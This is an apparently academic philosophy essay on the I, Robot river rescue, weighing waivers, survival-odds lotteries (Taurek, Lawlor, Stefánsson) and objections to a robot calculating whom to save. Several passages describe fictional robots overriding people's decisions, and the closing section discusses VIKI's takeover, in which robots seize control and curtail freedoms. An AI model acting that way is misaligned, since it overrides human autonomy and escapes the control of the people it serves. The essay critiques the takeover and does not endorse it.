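Suppose each person in the water has a claim, meaning a moral entitlement to have their rescue considered. People can usually waive their claims. If I tell you to keep a book you borrowed from me, I can't complain that you didn't return it. Perhaps Spooner waived his claim to rescue when he shouted for the robot to save Sarah. If so, hers was the only claim left, and her 11% chance of survival didn't have to be weighed against his 45%. The robot would then have wronged Sarah by passing over her claim and Spooner by overruling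 a decision that was his to make.

This seems to be the strongest rule-based version of Spooner's complaint. It doesn't need a special rule for children, since it would apply equally if Sarah were forty. It doesn't need a cut-off either, as long as she had some real chance. It also allows that the NS-4 would have been right to save Spooner if he had kept quiet. His waiver is presumably conditional, so he would still have had a claim to be next if the robot had reached Sarah's car and found her dead.

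A waiver also differs from an order. Someone who shouts "save me" gives an order but waives nothing, so shouting gives no one priority under this rule. If two adults each ask the robot to save the other, both have waived their claim to be rescued, and the robot faces the same choice as before.

Eskens discusses an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan that supports taking such requests seriously. A mother about to be killed by her own son asks a bystander not to defend her, because the defence would harm him. Killing the son anyway would plausibly wrong her. Eskens doubts that the same reasoning applies to Beth, who risked her life for Anne but never asked anyone to leave her behind. Anne was a stranger to her, and agreeing to run a 15% risk of death is very different from agreeing to die. Spooner's case falls between the mother's and Beth's, because Sarah was a stranger to him but he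 did ask.

An outcome-based critic will reply that a person's life is no less worth saving because they give up their claim to rescue. If the robot respected Spooner's wishes, it would be trading a 45% chance of saving someone for an 11% chance. A defender of waivers has to accept this loss and say that Spooner was entitled to impose it on himself. A robot that follows Asimov's laws in effect acts as the critic would want. Before Powell walks into the sun in *Runaround*, Donovan demands a lottery to decide which of them will go, and Powell rigs it so that he takes the risk himself. A human friend has to accept that decision, but the old robot overrides it as soon as it notices the danger, because the First Law makes no exception for people who volunteer.

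The other objection is that Spooner may not have been in a state to waive anything. He was badly hurt, trapped and about to drown. English law presumes that adults can make their own decisions unless they are shown to be unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Spooner could certainly communicate, but it is less clear whether he understood what he was choosing. He may not have realised that the robot could save only one of them, and "save her" might have meant "save her first". He probably didn't know the percentages. His later insistence that 11% was enough suggests that knowing them would not have changed his mind, but he says this after years of survivor's guilt, and the robot could not have known it at the time.

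Shock alone does not show that the request was confused. Many adults would say calmly, when in no danger, that they would want a rescuer to save a child before them. A robot that dismissed every waiver made in mortal danger would dismiss nearly all waivers, since people seldom need to give up a rescue at any other time. Adults could record their wishes in advance, as organ donors do, so that a shout during the rescue only had to confirm an earlier decision. Without such a record, a clear and repeated request to save a child seems good enough to act on if the person knows they may die as a result. Spooner's shout may have met that standard, but the film leaves room for doubt. If the robot did doubt the request, that alone would not be a reason to save him, and the robot would go back to the rule it would have used if he had said nothing.

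### Following a rule and holding a rule-based theory

The NS-4 presumably followed the rule "save the likeliest survivor", which is as much a rule as "children first". A programmer could write either in a single line. A utilitarian might choose the NS-4's rule because it usually saves more people, but would want an exception if Spooner had a 40% chance of surviving without help. A deontologist might choose the same rule because it applies to everyone alike, and might object to the exception if the company had promised the public not to make any.

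Conversely, a utilitarian might design robots with poor sensors to always help the nearest person, believing that more people would die if the robots relied on their own estimates of who would survive. The robots would follow a simple rule without calculating anything, but the designer would have chosen that rule entirely for its results. Philosophers distinguish the steps an agent uses to choose, called its decision procedure, from the standard that makes the choice right. Grau mentions this distinction in discussing utilitarianism.

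## Should a better chance of survival decide who is saved?

Suppose Sarah had been Spooner's age and neither of them had said anything. They would then differ only in their chances of survival, 45% for Spooner and 11% for Sarah. A machine designed to save as many people as possible on average would rescue Spooner, and most people would probably agree with that choice. Some philosophers would disagree, because Sarah would lose as much by dying as he would, and it would hardly be her fault that she was harder to save. They would have the robot choose by coin toss or some other lottery, even though fewer people would survive on average.

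### From numbers to odds

The argument for a coin toss was originally about the number of people who could be saved. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a supply of a drug that six people need to stay alive. One, David, needs all of it, while the other five need a fifth each. Most people would give it to the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek has David ask, "Worse for whom?" David's death would be worse for David. Each of the five would lose only his own life, so nobody faces a loss five times as great as David's.

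If neither outcome is simply worse, the rescuer needs another way to choose. Taurek asks, "Why not give each person an equal chance to survive?" (quoted in *Save the Five*, a later reply to him). He would toss a coin, even with fifty people on one side. Because he never quite claims that everyone else must do so, *Save the Five* separates his followers who require a coin toss from those who think the rescuer may pick either group.

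In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replied that losses do add up. Fifty headaches can involve more suffering than one migraine when the same person has them all, and Parfit saw no reason why the sum should stop making sense when fifty people have one each. He also thought that equal respect favours the larger group: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Frances Kamm argued by substitution, in a passage that Lawlor (2006) discusses in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*. Kamm's first step is that it is worse if B and C die than if only B dies. Her second is that A matters as much as B, so it is also worse if B and C die than if only A dies. Taurek can reject the first step, since he accepts only that C's death is worse for C.

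Kamm's argument can be adapted to the river case. It would be better for Sarah to have a 45% chance of survival than an 11% chance. Spooner matters as much as Sarah, so a 45% chance for him is better than an 11% chance for her. Taurek could again reply that the higher chance for Sarah is better only from her point of view.

Parfit's slogan is harder to adapt here because there is only one person in each car. Rivera-López (2008) points out the difference in *Probabilities in Tragic Choices*. Suppose a rescuer would toss a coin between A and B, but goes straight to B when C is beside B. A then loses any chance of rescue so that C's presence can count for something. If the rescuer goes straight to B because B's odds have risen from 50% to 100%, A loses just as much, but only B benefits. So a person who saves the five out of respect for each of them does not yet have a reason to save Spooner.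 Rivera-López grants that this contrast is controversial. His overall view is that unequal numbers and unequal odds pose structurally similar problems, and that some version of consequentialism looks most promising for the odds.

### What each lottery does in the river

Taurek's drug always works, so people with an equal chance of getting it have an equal chance of surviving. In the river, a coin toss gives Spooner and Sarah the same chance that the robot will try to save them, but Spooner is about four times as likely to survive if it does. An *equalising lottery* corrects for this by giving Sarah a higher chance of being chosen, so that both have the same overall chance of surviving. A *weighted lottery* instead favours Spooner, because each person's chance of being chosen is proportional to their chance of surviving if chosen.

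If *p* is the probability that the robot tries to save Sarah, the equalising lottery requires 0.11*p* = 0.45(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.45 / 0.56, or about 80%. The weighted lottery reverses these odds and sends the robot to Spooner about 80% of the time. If neither can survive without help, the results are as follows, with small rounding differences.

| Procedure | Robot tries for Sarah | Spooner survives | Sarah survives | Someone survives |
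|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to Spooner | 0% | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| Weighted lottery | 19.6% | 36.2% | 2.2% | 38.3% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 22.5% | 5.5% | 28% |
| Equalising lottery | 80.4% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 17.7% |
| Always go to Sarah | 100% | 0% | 11% | 11% |

Across all the lotteries, raising Sarah's chance of survival by one percentage point lowers Spooner's by 4.09 points, because the robot can try to save her more often only by trying to save him less often. Choosing between the lotteries therefore means deciding how far to lower his chance to raise hers at that rate.

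### Should the robot toss a coin at any odds?

Lawlor imagines a rescuer who can try to save either Smith, with a 10% chance of success, or Jones, with a 20% chance. He argues that Taurek, to be consistent, has to toss a coin here too, because each attempt is better for the person it might save and Taurek denies that either is better overall. The same reasoning would require him to toss a coin however large the gap between their chances.

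Lawlor tests this with two more pairs of odds. If Smith's chance is 19.9% and Jones's is 20%, a coin toss leads to one extra death in every 2,000 accidents. If Smith's chance is 0.01% and Jones's is 99.99%, a coin toss leads to about 50 extra deaths in every hundred accidents, and Smith gains only half of a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Lawlor expects many people to toss the coin when the odds are nearly equal and to go straight to Jones when they are far apart. Neither Taurek nor someone who always follows the odds can explain the switch, since each gives the same answer both times. Lawlor's explanation is that a successful rescue and a chance for each person are both valuable, and that either can outweigh the other.

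People may favour the coin toss at 19.9% against 20% for another reason. No rescuer could tell those odds apart in practice, and a coin toss would lower the expected number of survivors so little that even someone who cared only about survivors would hardly object. The example supports Lawlor only if people would still want the coin toss when they were certain of the figures. He also doesn't say how to weigh the two values. For each percentage point of survival chance that Smith gains, Jones loses almost exactly one point when their odds are nearly equal and 9,999 when they are far apart. In the river case Jones loses 4.09, and Lawlor gives no way to judge whether that is too much.

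Rivera-López objects that coin tosses are wasteful. If one person has a 2% chance of survival and the other is certain to survive if helped, a coin toss leaves a 49% chance of saving nobody, which Rivera-López calls "extremely counterintuitive". A coin toss between saving one person and saving a hundred at least guarantees that somebody survives. In the river, if the robot goes to Spooner, there is a 55% chance that nobody survives, and a coin toss raises this to 72%. But Rivera-López also doubts that common sense would require the rescuer to abandon someone with a 98% chance for someone who was certain to survive, so this view is close to Lawlor's when the chances are nearly equal.

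Taurek could ask for whom the waste is worse. It is worse only for the person with better odds, who would otherwise have been saved. But someone who refuses to add up different people's losses can still compare them and think that the larger individual loss matters more. In the 2% case, tossing a coin instead of choosing the safer rescue lowers one person's chance of survival by 50 percentage points and raises the other's by one. In the river case, it lowers Spooner's chance by 22.5 points and raises Sarah's by 5.5.

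Taurek would have to resist even this. Parfit shows that Taurek's reasoning would also allow a rescuer to save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life. Taurek holds that the arm's owner may save it, and that the rescuer may do whatever the owner may do. Parfit answers that people have a special permission to protect their own arms, which a bystander with nothing to lose does not share. For the same reason, it would have been permissible for Sarah to save herself before Spooner if she had been able to, but this doesn't show that the robot should be indifferent between her 11% chance of survival and his 45% chance.

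### Making the chances of survival equal

Taurek wrote of an equal chance *to survive*, which a coin toss does not provide in the river case. Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, states the principle that Taurek seems to use: give each person the greatest chance of survival that everyone else can have as well. When the two people's chances of survival if rescued are 45% and 11%, that equal chance is 8.8%, and only the equalising lottery provides it.

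Two referees of Lawlor's paper worried that a principle of equal chances invites *levelling down*, making some people worse off for the sake of equality when nobody gains. The rescuer could toss a coin between Smith and Jones and, if Jones won, tie bricks to their own feet before swimming out. That would cut Jones's chance of survival if helped from 20% to 10%, the same as Smith's, so each would have a 5% chance overall. Lawlor agrees that this is absurd, but replies that the coin should decide only whom the rescuer tries to save, and that the rescuer should then try as hard as possible.

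Smith and Jones can have equal chances without the bricks. If a rescuer went to Smith two-thirds of the time and to Jones one-third, each would have a 6.7% chance of survival, which is better for both than 5%. Compared with an ordinary coin toss, this lottery raises Smith's chance from 5% to 6.7% and lowers Jones's from 10% to 6.7%. Rivera-López calls the objection to such lotteries a levelling-down objection, but Smith gains from the lottery. The objection is that Jones loses twice as much as Smith gains.

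A stranger problem with the equalising lottery is that the harder a person is to save, the more often the rescuer has to try. With an 11% chance of survival if helped, Sarah gets about 80% of the attempts. If that chance were only 1%, she would get about 98% of them, and both her and Spooner's overall chances would fall below 1%. At 0.1%, the robot would hardly ever go to him. But if her chance were exactly zero, the robot could not save her, so it would always go to Spooner and his chance would jump to 45%. His life could therefore depend on whether the robot estimated Sarah's chance as zero or just above zero.

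In Rivera-López's example, one person has a 2% chance of surviving if rescued and the other is certain to survive. An equalising lottery between them leaves a chance of more than 96% that nobody survives. The lottery was meant to stop good odds from giving anyone an advantage, but it makes the person with better odds less likely to be chosen. A coin toss avoids this because it gives both people the same chance of being chosen, whatever their odds of survival.

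### Weighting the lottery by the odds

A weighted lottery seems a sensible compromise, because Sarah keeps some chance of rescue and Spooner keeps most of his. Lawlor has some sympathy for such lotteries when the groups differ in size, but objects that they can go badly wrong. In a weighted lottery between one person and a million, the one might win, and the rescuer would have to let a million people die. If two people's chances of surviving with the rescuer's help were 0.01% and 99.99%, the lottery would, about once in 10,000 accidents, make the rescuer leave the person who was almost sure to survive and swim towards the one who was almost sure to drown.

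In a hundred accidents like the one in the river, the weighted lottery would send the robot to Sarah about twenty times. It would save her in about two of the hundred, and Spooner would die in about nine more than if the robot always went to him. Sarah's lower odds also count against her twice, because the robot is about a quarter as likely to try to save her and about a quarter as likely to succeed if it tries. Overall, Spooner is nearly seventeen times as likely as Sarah to survive, which is an odd result for a procedure meant to be fair to her.

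The usual justification for weighting does not extend to odds of survival either. Bradley describes a version by the philosopher Jens Timmermann, in which the rescuer spins a wheel with an equal sector for each person in danger. If two people are on one island and one is on another, the pair have two of the three sectors, and if either wins, the rescuer saves both. The larger group is therefore more likely to be saved, even though each person is counted individually. In the river, Spooner and Sarah would have one sector each, so the spin would be equivalent to a coin toss. Giving Spooner a larger sector because of his better odds would need a separate justification.

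### Is a chance worth more to someone who has none?

Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, offers a possible reason. A pair of shoes is worth more to someone with no shoes than to someone with ten pairs. Similarly, Stefánsson thinks the same increase in a person's chance of survival usually has more moral value when that chance is low. Suppose two patients will die without a kidney and there is only one. Raising a patient's chance from 0% to 50% has more moral value than raising it from 50% to 100%, so tossing a coin is better than giving the kidney straight to either patient. This view doesn't support tying on bricks, because lowering Jones's chance removes value and adds none for Smith.

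Stefánsson illustrates the idea by taking the value of a chance to be its square root. If the robot goes to Spooner with probability *p*, the total value of the two people's chances in the river case is √(0.45*p*) + √(0.11(1 − *p*)). The total is highest, at 0.748, when *p* is 0.45 / 0.56, as in the weighted lottery. It is 0.709 for a coin toss, 0.671 for always going to Spooner and 0.595 for the equalising lottery.

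The result depends heavily on the square root, though, which Stefánsson uses only as a simple example. Its curve is infinitely steep at zero, so a small enough first increase in Sarah's chance can outweigh a loss to Spooner almost any number of times larger. On a gentler curve, holding a lottery makes sense only if a small increase from zero is worth more than 4.09 times as much as the same increase at 45%, because each percentage point Sarah gains takes 4.09 points from Spooner. Someone who thinks it is worth only twice as much should send the robot straight to Spooner. It is hard to see what could settle how steep the curve should be, other than people's intuitions about cases like this one.

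Unequal numbers and unequal odds also lead to different lotteries under the square root. If a rescuer can certainly save either four people or one, the best lottery gives the four about a 94% chance of being chosen. If the choice is between one person with an 80% chance of survival and another with a 20% chance, the best lottery gives the likelier survivor only an 80% chance of being chosen. The ratio of expected survivors is four to one in both cases, but the lotteries differ because four people who each start from zero gain more value than one person whose chance is already fairly high. If Stefánsson is right, unequal numbers and unequal odds are less alike than Rivera-López thinks.

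Some readers will dislike any lottery that risks saving one person instead of ninety-nine. In response, Stefánsson suggests that the value of extra chance may start to rise again when someone is very close to certain survival. That would give a robot more reason to go straight to a person it was almost certain to save. It would not change Spooner's case, because his chance of survival never gets above 45%.

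#### If Spooner might survive alone

Stefánsson's view matters more if Spooner has some chance of getting out by himself. A machine that counts survivors would switch to Sarah only if Spooner's chance of surviving without help were above 34%. If the machine valued chances by their square roots and had to go straight to one of them, it would switch at about 11.5%, since √0.115 + √0.11 ≈ √0.45. A 12% chance of escape is much easier to believe than one above 34%, so on this view the NS-4 might have chosen wrongly even if all its figures were right.

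Weak Pigou–Dalton for chances is a weaker principle that does not depend on the shape of a curve. It adapts a principle economists use for incomes. Suppose Ahmed has a 50% chance of surviving the next year and Bogart has a two-thirds chance, and someone can raise either man's chance by ten percentage points. If the men are alike in every other relevant way, the principle favours helping Ahmed, because he is more likely to die. The expected number of deaths is the same whichever man receives the help.

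This principle would settle some rescues that a machine counting survivors would treat as ties. Suppose the man on the branch has a 60% chance of survival if helped and 40% if left, while the woman going under has a 20% chance if helped and none if left. Each would gain 20 points, and the expected number of survivors is 0.60 either way. Under the principle, the rescuer should help the woman. The principle also supports a coin toss between two people who each have a 45% chance if helped and none if left. It doesn't apply to the original river case, where the possible gains are 45 and 11 points, because it covers only cases with equal gains.

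#### What kind of chance is it?

Both views imply that tossing a coin for the kidney is better than giving it directly to either patient. This is puzzling because one patient lives and one dies however the coin lands, and neither result is better than if that patient had simply been chosen. A defender can reply that the results do differ, because after a toss the patient who dies has had a chance. Otherwise the defender must deny that one option is at least as good as another whenever its outcome is at least as good in every possible case. Stefánsson is willing to count the chance as part of the outcome for some purposes, but the puzzle is a real objection to valuing chances for their own sake.

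A chance of survival also benefits the person who has it only if it is more than somebody's estimate. When new evidence shows that a woman is more likely to survive than her doctors thought, the news may cheer her up, but her situation has not improved. Stefánsson therefore relies on a theory of objective chance, according to which a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads even if the laws of physics already determine how it will land. Sarah's 11% may not be a chance of this kind. It might only reflect the robot's ignorance about whether her door was jammed. In that case, going to her with a probability of 20% would give her an objective chance of a rescue attempt, but possibly no objective chance of survival.

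Another objection concerns very small chances. Suppose a rescuer could either raise one person's chance of survival from zero to almost 100%, or raise the chances of a million people from zero to one in a million each. Stefánsson's view favours the million, even though there is about a 37% chance that none of them would survive. He accepts that some people will find this hard to believe, and suggests they could combine his view with limits on adding up small benefits.

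Once the patients have tossed a coin for the kidney, the loser's chance is back to zero. Stefánsson argues that this is no reason to toss again, because the lottery has already dealt with the patients' claims and losing it doesn't create a new one. A robot that held a lottery would also have to stick to the result. If Sarah won, it would have to keep swimming towards her rather than hold another lottery because Spooner now had no chance.

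### Choosing before anyone is in the water

One can defend following the odds without adding different people's losses together. Bradley imagines that the Joker has three hostages and will divide them at random into a pair and a single person. Before the division, Batman has to state on a form whether to save the larger or the smaller group. He chooses the larger group, which gives each hostage a two-thirds chance of survival, whereas a coin toss would give each only a half. After dividing the hostages, the Joker loses the form and asks for another. Under the equal-chance principle, Batman should now toss a coin, because one particular hostage is alone. Bradley thinks it would be absurd for Batman to change his answer, since he always knew that somebody would end up alone.

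The same reasoning can be applied to odds of survival. Suppose Spooner and Sarah know that their cars will go into the river, but not which of them will be in the car that is easier to reach. Each has a 50% chance of being the one with 45% odds. If the robot always saves the person with the better odds, each has a 22.5% chance of surviving. The weighted lottery gives each about 19%, a coin toss 14% and the equalising lottery 8.8%. If they thought only of their own survival, both would want the robot to save the person with the better odds.

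*Save the Five* uses a similar device to break a choice between groups into separate choices about individuals. In the river case, the robot's designer could first consider Spooner alone. Saving him only if he is in the easier car gives him a 22.5% chance of survival, and saving him only if he is in the harder car gives him 5.5%. Nobody else is affected, so the designer should obviously choose the easier car. The same reasoning applies to Sarah. Together, the two decisions always send the robot to the easier car, without the designer ever trading one person's chance for the other's.

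This appeals to contractualists, who hold that an act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They can justify to each person a policy of following the odds, because it gave that person the best chance anyone could have had on equal terms. This policy leads to the same choices as maximising expected survivors, which sometimes means not trying to save the larger group. Suppose the robot could try to save either five people together, with a 2% chance of saving them all, or one person, with a 45% chance. If six people were equally likely to be in any of the six places, going to the five would give each of them a 1.7% chance of survival, while going to the one would give each 7.5%.

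Sarah could object that she was never in that position of ignorance, or that it ended when the cars hit the water. Timmermann argues that people might accept a somewhat lower overall chance of survival to make sure that nobody would later disregard their claim completely. Bradley answers that Timmermann gives no reason to think this is rational. In the river case, tossing a coin instead of saving the person with the better odds would reduce each person's overall chance by more than a third. A small reduction might be reasonable, and the weighted lottery's reduction of about three percentage points is not absurd. But in return people would get an 11% chance of survival, and only if they turned out to be the one with the worse odds and then won the draw.

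Bradley also discusses Kamm's more general worry that people who didn't know their positions might agree to a policy of killing one person to save five, which would not make the killing right. Bradley replies that such a killing would be wrong both before and after people learned their positions, so the example gives Batman no reason to change his mind. In the river case nobody has to be killed, so appealing to people's advance agreement does not excuse something forbidden.

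The argument suits a machine particularly well because the people who write its rule choose it before anyone is in the water. It is weaker when some people can predict that they will have the worse odds. A wheelchair user knows that they would probably be harder to get out of a sinking car than most other people. If robots always followed the odds, that person would come last in nearly every accident and would have no self-interested reason to accept the rule. Children are a less clear case. A person choosing one rule for a whole life might accept worse treatment at twelve in exchange for better treatment at forty, but a child who drowned at twelve would never receive the better treatment.

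So the designers have good reason to make the robot save the person with the better chance when the gap is wide and either person could just as easily have been in the other's place. The gap between 45% and 11% seems wide enough. When the gap is smaller than the robot's likely error, a coin toss gives both people a chance with very little loss in expected survival. When the same group keeps having the worse odds, the designers need to give some weight to fairness, even if some lives are lost as a result, or find a way to improve that group's odds.

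The rule for choosing whom to save affects which improvements look worthwhile. In *The New Taurek Problem*, Hirose imagines a rescuer who can radio a sinking ship and tell its six crew members how to divide between two lifeboats, only one of which the rescuer can reach. A utilitarian would put five in one boat and save them, leaving the sixth to drown. Someone who planned to toss a coin to choose the boat would have no reason to prefer one division over another, since everyone would have a 50% chance and three people would survive on average. Hirose finds this indifference hard to accept, because an even split would guarantee three survivors. He concludes that rescuers should save the greater number.

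The makers of the NS-4 could also influence the odds, for example by designing better equipment for freeing children from cars. If the equipment raised Sarah's chance from 11% to 40%, a robot that tossed a coin would save about 14 or 15 more people in a hundred accidents like hers. A robot that followed the odds would save no more people, because it would still go to Spooner every time. The equipment would help a child who was alone in the water, but a company that tested it only on accidents like Sarah's would conclude it was useless.

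## Is the machine wrong to calculate at all?

All but the simplest rules considered so far have the robot use the odds in some way. On the reading Grau prefers to the "pot odds" one, Spooner objects to the calculation itself, because a rescuer who needs to calculate at such a moment is morally blind.

Grau bases this reading partly on a second rescue, near the end of the film. Susan Calvin is in danger just as the robot Sonny is about to help Spooner defeat VIKI and, Spooner believes, save humanity. Spooner orders Sonny to save "the girl" instead. Grau thinks both scenes suggest that a human would rightly save the girl without reflecting, while a robot stops to calculate.

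Spooner's words don't fit this reading perfectly. He says that 11% was "more than enough", which is a judgement about a number. If the NS-4 had been unable to estimate odds and had pulled him out by reflex, because his was the first face it saw, he would hardly have been satisfied. If it had done a long calculation and then gone to Sarah, he would probably not have complained. So at least part of his anger is about whom the robot saved rather than how it decided.

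### The man who saves his wife

Grau borrows the phrase "one thought too many" from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who introduced it in *Persons, character and morality* (1981). Williams was answering Charles Fried, who had argued that nobody may favour a person's interests just because of who that person is. In a passage that Smyth quotes in *Integration and Authority* (2018), Fried considers a man who can save only one of two people "in equal peril", one of whom is his wife. Fried saw that his principle seemed to require the man to toss a coin, which he thought would be absurd. Callcut explains that Fried's solution was to say that luck had already served as a lottery. The husband is not being unfair to the stranger, because the stranger's spouse could just as easily have been the one on deck.

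Williams objected to giving the husband a justification of this kind. The wife might hope that his only thought would be that she was his wife, without the further thought that a man may save his wife in such situations. He saves her either way, but the further thought matters because of what it suggests about his love for her. Smyth imagines the wife treading water, calm because her husband is the rescuer, until she sees him take out a coin and concludes that he has never loved her.

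Smyth finds two mistakes in Williams's presentation. Williams focuses on what the husband thinks as he acts, but a moral theory need not ask anyone to think about permissibility during a rescue. Williams also seems to oppose any theoretical justification of the husband's choice, although it is reasonable to ask afterwards why he was right. Smyth thinks a narrower problem remains, which is whether people can fit a theory's justification into the way they live and love.

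### Two strangers

In Fried's case, only the marriage distinguishes the two people, and without it the husband might as well toss a coin. The NS-4 was roughly in the position of a husband without that tie. Both people in the river were strangers to it, though their odds of survival differed. "A girl is drowning" and "a man is drowning" are each reason enough to act, but the robot could act on only one. It needed some further thought to choose between them, whether about age, distance, odds or a coin.

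Mukerji accepts Grau's comparison and suggests that the extra thought causes the robot to save the wrong person. Williams's objection is different, because the husband's extra thought doesn't change whom he saves. To show that the robot's calculation led it to the wrong choice, someone would first have to show that Sarah was the right person to save, and Williams's argument doesn't help with that.

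Calvin's rescue is closer to Williams's example, because Spooner is personally attached to her. But he wants Sonny to act on that attachment. A man may save his own friend without deliberating, but it doesn't follow that other rescuers should put his friend first, since the other people in danger have friends too.

Callcut discusses a variant closer to a rescue robot's position, in which the rescuer is the ship's captain and can save either his wife or a group of strangers. A captain has a duty to treat passengers fairly and equally, so it seems wrong for him to choose his wife, though a man who loved her deeply might do so anyway. Callcut concludes that love and morality can conflict. A rescue robot is like a captain whose wife is safe at home, because it has the duty to be fair and no love that conflicts with it. If such a captain refused even to consider how many people he could reach,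 we would call him negligent.

### The case for calculating

Medical staff who sort casualties after a crash openly calculate who will die without immediate treatment, who can wait and who is probably beyond help. Few people think this shows a lack of feeling. A nurse who instead went to whichever patient moved her most might seem warmer, but more of the patients would die. More people would also die if rescue robots always went to the child.

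A written calculation is also easier to correct than an instinct. Because the British liver score was a formula, critics could examine it and show that it put younger patients at a disadvantage. A rescuer who acts on instinct might spend thirty years favouring people who resemble his own family without anyone, including himself, noticing.

The philosopher Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) offers consequentialists a way to accept much of Williams's complaint. It separates two views that people often confuse. *Subjective consequentialism* holds that an agent facing a choice should always try to work out which act would do the most good, and then try to do it. *Objective consequentialism* holds that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the agent arrives at it. The first view prescribes a decision procedure, while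 the second only gives a standard for judging acts. Railton's *sophisticated consequentialist* tries to meet that standard by whatever way of thinking works best, which often means not thinking about consequences.

Emergencies are Railton's simplest example. Sometimes the best result depends on acting without stopping to deliberate, so a sophisticated consequentialist will develop a habit of helping promptly. The habit will occasionally lead to a mistake that a moment's thought would have prevented. Railton would still call that act wrong, but the habit is worth having if stopping to think would do more harm overall.

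The river case can show when a closer look is worth the delay. Suppose 45% and 11% are the chances if the robot moves immediately, and it can't tell which car is which without a closer look. If it picks a car at random, there is a 28% chance that somebody survives. If it looks first and then goes to Spooner, the chance is 45% minus however much the delay reduces it. Looking is worthwhile unless it lowers his chance by more than 17 percentage points. A human diver who had to swim to both cars might easily lower it that much, but a robot that could assess both from the bank in a fraction of a second would lose almost no time.

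Most of Railton's other reasons for not calculating also depend on human psychology. A timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will lose his nerve. A tightrope walker must not reflect on the value of concentrating. Railton describes two husbands. John explains his devotion to his wife, Anne, by saying that people should help each other when they are in a special position to do so, and Anne might well be hurt to hear it. Juan looks after Linda because he loves her, though he would try to live differently if he thought their life together was morally indefensible. A consequentialist can prefer Juan's way of thinking because it leads to better marriages.

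Railton's argument shows that consequentialists need not want everyone to calculate, but it gives them fewer reasons to stop a robot from doing so. Unlike a person, the NS-4 has no marriage that calculating could spoil, and it cannot lose its nerve. Consequentialists would have a reason to stop it if people distrusted calculating robots so much that they refused the robots' help, and surveys could help establish whether they do.

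Grau doubts that Railton's distinction answers Williams's objection, because Williams was concerned with how a theory justifies the husband's choice as well as with what the husband thinks. A consequentialist can let him act from love, but only because loving husbands make the world better. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, similarly argue that the problem extends beyond a consequentialist's motives to the conditions that govern their friendships. These objections are serious for spouses and friends, but between strangers there is no relationship for the justification to undermine.

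A different utilitarian reply, which *The Alienation Objection* calls the subsumption strategy, is that utilitarian motives can include direct concern for particular people. A rescuer who wants Spooner to live and also wants Sarah to live, and who compares their odds only because it is impossible to save both, does not seem to overlook anything.

### A robot with no life of its own

Williams's complaint extends beyond rescues. People have projects and attachments that give their lives meaning, and utilitarianism can require them to set these aside whenever they could do more good elsewhere. Grau calls this the *integrity objection* and finds support for it in Susan Wolf's *Moral Saints* (1982), which describes a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. A saint who spends all their time feeding the hungry, for example, has no time to play the oboe. Wolf's Loving Saint gives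 up a fishing trip so gladly that one wonders whether he ever loved fishing, while her Rational Saint longs to go but doesn't let himself. Wolf thinks both seem to lack or deny "an identifiable, personal self".

Grau considers this a powerful objection to utilitarianism for people but a weak one for robots. A robot's makers largely decide whether it has projects and attachments, and they can leave them out. An NS-4 has no plans of its own, such as a fishing trip, to give up when it acts impartially. Grau adds that it might be immoral to give a robot a life that matters to it and then make it put impartial duty first. The Doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager*, who broke down after putting his friend first, is a fair example of the danger.

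The computer scientist James Gips objected to such limits, complaining that Asimov's laws were "laws for slaves" and did not suit "our magnificent robots". Grau replies that we may have good reasons not to make robots so magnificent. He sees nothing wrong with machines that exist to serve us, provided they lack consciousness, autonomy and the kind of self that could ask whether its life has meaning.

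This argument has limits even if its conclusion about the NS-4 is right. Grau admits that makers may be unable to predict how a robot will develop. Building a robot without attachments also doesn't prevent people from becoming attached to it. Two strangers in a river would not expect loyalty from a passing NS-4, but a woman who had lived with a care robot for ten years might feel betrayed if it left her to save a stranger with a better chance of survival, as the wife in Williams's example would.

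### The people on the receiving end

Grau's second argument concerns the people whom a utilitarian robot affects, so designing the robot differently doesn't answer it. He takes it from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls argued that utilitarians choose for a whole society in the way one person might sensibly choose for themselves. A person can sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because they get the relief as well as the pain. If someone else gets the relief, the total may be the same, but nothing compensates the person in pain. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

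Grau says most of us don't think that other people's gains can make up for suffering inflicted on someone innocent and unwilling. Individual rights exist largely to prevent such treatment, and it makes no difference whether a human or a robot violates them. Grau therefore thinks we have strong reasons to reject robots that would treat people as a utilitarian would.

Railton doubts that appeals to respect for persons can settle the dispute. Deontologists show respect by refusing to use people in certain ways, while consequentialists can say they show it by giving equal weight to everyone's good. Each side can point to acts the other permits that treat someone badly, and there may be no way to decide which side takes people more seriously without assuming the answer.

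Even if Grau's view of rights is correct, his argument barely applies to the river rescue, where the robot inflicted no harm on Sarah. If she had a right to rescue, then Spooner did too, and the robot could satisfy only one of them. It may have wronged Spooner by ignoring his attempt to give up his claim, but a robot could ignore that attempt without calculating anything.

A weaker version of Rawls's point does apply. A person choosing between a 45% and an 11% chance of survival would take the 45%, and the robot chooses between two people as if both chances belonged to one person. But this objection is close to Taurek's, which supports a coin toss. It doesn't show that the robot should have gone to Sarah or that her drowning violated her rights.

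Grau would have accepted the rescuer's calculation if the two in the river had been ordinary robots. He argues that conscious machines without individual identities should treat one another by utilitarian principles, and may even sacrifice one for the greater good. He compares this with a view Robert Nozick discussed, that utilitarianism is appropriate for animals but not for people. Sonny would be an exception because he seems to have his own identity.

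### VIKI and the river

The argument from rights fits VIKI's takeover much better, even though the robots try to be gentle. One robot explains, "We are attempting to avoid human losses during this transition." Grau notes that we never see the robots kill anyone while they take control, though some people who resist seem to be seriously hurt, and he finds no sign that the robots use more force than necessary. So anyone who condemns the takeover has to explain why it is wrong even if VIKI is right that people are destroying themselves. Rights provide an explanation, because some people are injured for a benefit that goes largely to others, and everyone loses freedoms they never agreed to give up.

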